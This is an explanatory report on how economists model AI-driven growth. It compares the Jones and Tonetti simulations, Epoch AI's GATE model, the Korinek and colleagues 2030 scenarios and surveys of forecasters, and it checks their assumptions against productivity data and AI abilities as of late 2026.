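The computer boom also seemed to have little effect on productivity at first, so a small effect from automation so far doesn't rule out a large one later. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, it estimates a 57% chance that the economy is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only a 21% chance based on total factor productivity (TFP).

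Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996, as companies invested in computers whose full benefits came later. When the bank's economists ran their model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising, but neither showed for certain that a boom had begun. Today's pattern could therefore be the start of a similar boom, or it could come from heavy investment that never leads to faster TFP growth.

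Frey doubts that AI will match even the computer boom. He cites a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity that grew only 0.2% in the year to late 2025, after removing the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. Even if he is wrong and AI repeats the 1990s boom, productivity would grow about 3% a year for a decade, far less than models of full automation predict.

### What computing implies for fuller automation

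The history of computing is strong evidence that an input can become almost free without making the whole economy grow much faster. Computers may still have contributed a lot, because nobody can tell from the steady growth rate how the economy would have grown without them. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without inventions such as electricity, semiconductors and the internet, and that AI may be the latest idea that keeps growth at 2%.

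The comparison is weaker as evidence about machines that can do most jobs. Even at its peak, the share of income going to computers was only 4.3%, while workers received well over half. Computers made calculation and record-keeping extremely cheap, but people still did most of the surrounding work. AI that could take over whole jobs would affect a much larger part of the economy, and the price of each calculation would matter less than the number of tasks that moved from people to machines.

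Slow reorganisation could still delay the gains. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities, even though they expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. Furman's description of American companies fits this view. He thinks perhaps 10% have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while most have not yet used it on a large scale and some have become less productive as their staff experiment with it. But the gains do not depend on every existing company changing, because new companies can organise their work around AI from the start and take business from the others.

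Computers' share of income could help show whether AI differs from earlier computing. If AI only makes existing computer tasks cheaper, the share should keep falling. If it takes over new tasks faster than prices fall, the share should rise well above its old peak of 4.3%. The rise would have to last for years to be convincing, because the share also rose in the late 1990s and then fell back.

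## What the models project and why they disagree

In one model, American growth could approach 10% a year by 2040 if every kind of machine improved as fast as computers have, but would reach about 2.5% by 2075 if machines improved only as fast as they have across private business. Projections differ even more between models. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists several estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, including 0.29 percentage points from a European Central Bank study and 30 points from the research institute Epoch AI.

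### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future by adding research to their model of past automation. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and more money goes into research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, so the tasks left to people still limit output.

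They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In one, machine productivity initially grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, their estimate for private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. For each rate they consider three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

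| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | close to 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | 9.6% |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | income is already infinite, unless people keep some tasks |

At the private business rate, the three outcomes look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If they never can, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. At the computer industry's rate, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

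The paper says that income at the private business rate will be 13% above its old trend in 2060, but that date doesn't fit its own growth rates. If growth rises gradually from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075, income is about 6% above trend in 2060 and reaches 13% around 2075.

The faster simulation overstates recent growth. It has income growing by more than 4% a year since 2020, while US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019. If the economy moved onto the simulated path at the end of 2026, growth would approach 10% in about 2047 and the singularity would come in the 2060s.

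These results come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. Some have since changed. In Jones's May slides, growth in the simulation that uses the computer industry's rate starts at 4.7% and rises to 7.3% and then 13.0%. Bayesian Investor dates the 13.0% figure to 2040. The slower simulation hardly changed. Bayesian Investor's July post, which seems to describe a newer version of the paper, gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so if 0.2 is right, Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

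### Increasing returns and the slow start

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number they call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. At the private business rate, they calculate it as follows:

1. Ideas get harder to find, so 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of 1%.
2. Each 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% more productive and machines 4.13% more productive.
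3. The gain from machines counts with a weight of 0.57, which is capital's long-run share of income (about 36%) divided by labour's. The weight allows for the extra capital that higher output pays for.

Φ is therefore (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ÷ 3, or 0.95. At the computer industry's rate, 1% more ideas makes machines 9.96% more productive, and Φ is 2.06.

When Φ is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and growth settles at a constant rate:

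long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. That rate is extremely sensitive to Φ, falling to 9% if Φ is 0.9 and 4% if Φ is 0.8. If capital's long-run share were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would be 1.01 and growth would never settle. The model's projections are therefore fairly firm for the next 50 years but depend too heavily on Φ to be of much use for the distant future.

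With Jones and Tonetti's Φ at 2.06, growth must eventually explode, but the acceleration starts slowly. Once capital's share has settled, the exponent in the growth equation from the second section is 2 − 1/Φ, or 1.51 here. Starting from 4.2%, growth takes about 23 years to double, 12 more to double again and 6 more to double a third time. The equation reaches its singularity after 46 years. The full simulation takes about 40, partly because a growing population also funds more research. As a rough check, Jones and Tonetti use 2.06 itself as the exponent and get 23 years, which makes the explosion look almost twice as fast as it is in their simulation.

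They also give an approximate formula that relates Φ to things economists can measure:

Φ ≈ (growth of human productivity + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

Here x is again the automation rate. Human productivity grows by 0.5% a year, and output initially grows by 3%, including population growth.

| σ | Φ with 1.7% of remaining tasks automated a year | Φ with 4% automated a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
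| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4%, the computer industry's initial rate, changes Φ more than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 does. At 1.7%, though, whether Φ is above or below one depends on σ.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the speed of automation depends mainly on how fast machines have improved in the past. In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), it depends on how much the world spends on AI:

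1. Spending on chips, and on research into better chips and software, increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
2. Developers use part of this compute to train larger AI models. Each task becomes automatable once the largest training run passes a certain size, although using more compute to run a smaller model can partly make up for less training.
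3. The rest of the compute runs digital workers on the tasks that AI can do.
4. The extra output pays for more chips and research.

Tasks are complements here too. Human and digital labour together combine with ordinary capital and, if the user chooses, a fixed supply of land or natural resources.

GATE's results are far more dramatic than Jones and Tonetti's. In its default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

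These figures are so large partly because the model has an imaginary planner choose all saving and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task will need. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research. Users can switch on uncertainty or reduce the planner's interest in research, but according to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, more than a fifth of output could go back into AI even with uncertainty about how much work AI can do. Epoch AI concludes that the world may be investing far too little, but the result could equally mean that the model leaves out some reasons investors hold back.

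*GATE* does include a penalty for building too fast. The cost of adding I units of capital to a stock of K is:

cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

The parameter a is roughly the number of years the economy needs to double its capital without serious extra cost. If a is 2, then in one year, adding 10% to the capital stock costs 10% more than usual, and doubling it costs twice as much as usual.

The default setting also lets workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks without limit and σ is 0.5. The economy's combined labour input then quadruples if all displaced workers move, but only doubles if none do.

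The treatment of physical work may matter even more. The model doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so enough compute automates nursing and wiring as well as programming, with no separate delay for building robots. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting weak links are mostly physical work.

Other simplifications slow growth in the model, which holds TFP constant and doesn't let AI speed up research in fields such as medicine or materials. Epoch AI says it hasn't yet calibrated the model to real-world data. It also worries that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would mean choosing the answer in advance.

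The model's default dates can no longer be right, because the growth it projects for 2027 depends on a scale of investment in 2025 that did not happen. This doesn't show that the feedback loop is wrong, since nobody has tried spending as much as the model assumes.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones also co-wrote a projection with much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes three possible paths to the start of 2030. It sets σ at 0.5 and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

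| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |

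All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI is in real use on types of work that make up 14% of the economy's tasks, and people use it about 10% of the time they do that work, so AI is involved in roughly 1.4% of tasks. The extreme scenario requires that share to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years.

It also requires far more capital. In the paper's model, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so increasing the stock by 56% would cost almost two years of GDP. Paying for that by 2030 would take roughly half of GDP every year, on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

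The result depends heavily on this assumption. Leaving unemployment aside, the paper's equations give these gains for the extreme scenario:

| Extra capital | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| As much as the paper assumes | 43% |
| 10% more than without AI | 11% |
| None | 4% |

Without more capital, AI takes over tasks faster than the economy can supply machines to do them, as in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment. Even the scenario in the middle row requires extra investment of about 10% of GDP a year. The gain could be larger than these figures if AI systems need much less equipment per task than the paper assumes.

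Faster research hardly matters over such a short period. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. In the model, AI increases research spending only by raising GDP, and a larger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. The model also doesn't let new ideas speed up automation, so Korinek and colleagues think their estimate is probably a lower limit. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

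### What economists and other forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the general public. Each person made forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without conditions and then assuming each of three levels of AI ability in 2030.

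| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; wash dishes as fast as people; drive a taxi anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical work; finish years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory |

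On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress would be moderate or rapid, counting an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Yet the median forecast in all five groups was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, and experts overall expect around 4%.

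Economists gave several reasons for expecting rapid progress without rapid growth. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, the population is ageing, governments may restrict AI, and power supplies and other infrastructure may fall short. As an example of slow adoption, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

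Growth could also be slow at first under the definition of rapid progress, because replacing a person with AI that costs as much saves nothing. In the rapid scenario, experts expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That alone would reduce labour by about 0.5% a year, so output per worker would grow faster than the GDP forecast suggests.

Even so, 3.5% is low for an economy in which machines can do most jobs. If growth were 3.5% instead of 2.5% from 2030 to 2050, output would be about 21% higher by the end. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's production function gives the same gain if machines can do unlimited amounts of just 13% of people's current work, as long as workers move to other tasks and capital grows. If nobody moves and capital stays fixed, machines would have to do a little over half of people's current work. The economists' forecast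 can therefore be right only if firms leave most of AI's abilities unused for 20 years or the economy adjusts very badly. Both are possible, but older technologies are weak evidence for such a long delay, because none of them could do most jobs.

Forecasts of AI's abilities don't translate reliably into forecasts of growth. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it. They then ran each person's answers through their model, and the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. The public's direct forecast in the earlier survey was 2.5%. The two surveys covered different people at different times, but the gap is too large to come from that alone. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

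Karger and colleagues find the same pattern among experts, who disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued that the pace of progress was the main source of disagreement.

### The projections compared

The next table also includes two results from earlier sections. It leaves out Restrepo's long-run result, in which output grows as fast as computing power, because that result has no date.

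| Projection | σ | Tasks automated | Speed of automation | Is research automated? | Growth and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | not needed for small gains | about 5% | over 10 years | no | TFP 0.7% higher after 10 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business rate | 0.3 | 81% in 2023, including all past automation, and rising | 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year at first | yes | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
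| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry rate | 0.3 | 81% in 2023, then nearly all by 2060 | 4% of the remaining tasks a year at first | yes | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.5 | 4% of labour's tasks done with AI, half of them automated | by 2030 | only slightly | 2.4% a year by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 30% of labour's tasks done with AI, nine-tenths of them automated | by 2030 | only slightly | 15.4% a year by 2030 |
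| *GATE*, default | below 1 | eventually all | depends on investment | chips and software only | 23% in 2027 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 | all software research, 5% of other tasks | done at the start | yes | singularity within 6 years |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | no model | most tasks possible by 2030 | each forecaster decides | possible by 2030 | 3.5% a year by 2050 |

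The projections depend most on the assumed speed of automation. Korinek and colleagues get growth of 2.4% or 15.4% from the same model with the same σ, mainly by changing how much work AI does by 2030 and how well it does it. Jones and Tonetti get 2.5% in 2075 or almost 10% in 2040, also holding σ fixed, by changing how fast machines improve. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks Jones's model would project similar growth if it assumed general-purpose robots by about 2030.

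The other assumptions matter at different times. Over the next few years, the supply of capital can change the result by a factor of ten, while automated research adds almost nothing. Over several decades, research matters much more because it improves the machines that take over the remaining tasks. σ matters most while people still do much of the work. Once machines can do everything, labour no longer limits growth, whatever the value of σ.

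### Assumed and actual abilities in late 2026

AI has already passed parts of the slower scenarios in cognitive work. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, roughly the slow scenario's standard for 2030. In the August survey, 40% of American adults said AI would never make a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry had already gone to two of the people behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. But people chose the problem and designed the system to solve it, so AlphaFold doesn't settle whether AI can make such a discovery.

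Automation of physical work is further behind. Even Bayesian Investor, who is optimistic about robots, wrote in July that their software was still incomplete and that training a robot for many particular tasks might be expensive. The projections in which machines take over nearly all tasks can't come true unless robots can do most physical work, however good AI becomes at cognitive work.

Some of the models' inputs are also out of date, including Jones and Tonetti's measurements of automation. Korinek and colleagues based their mid-2026 starting point on data from late 2025, and Claude, the AI system whose use they measured, has improved a great deal since then. Their estimate that AI is involved in 1.4% of tasks is probably too low now, but the true share would have to be many times higher to put the economy near the extreme scenario.

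GDP data can't yet show which scenario is closest to reality. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP in the three scenarios differs by only a few tenths of a percent until mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The share of work that people do with AI should distinguish the scenarios sooner, because it would have to more than double every year to reach the extreme scenario but grow by only about a third a year to reach the modest one.
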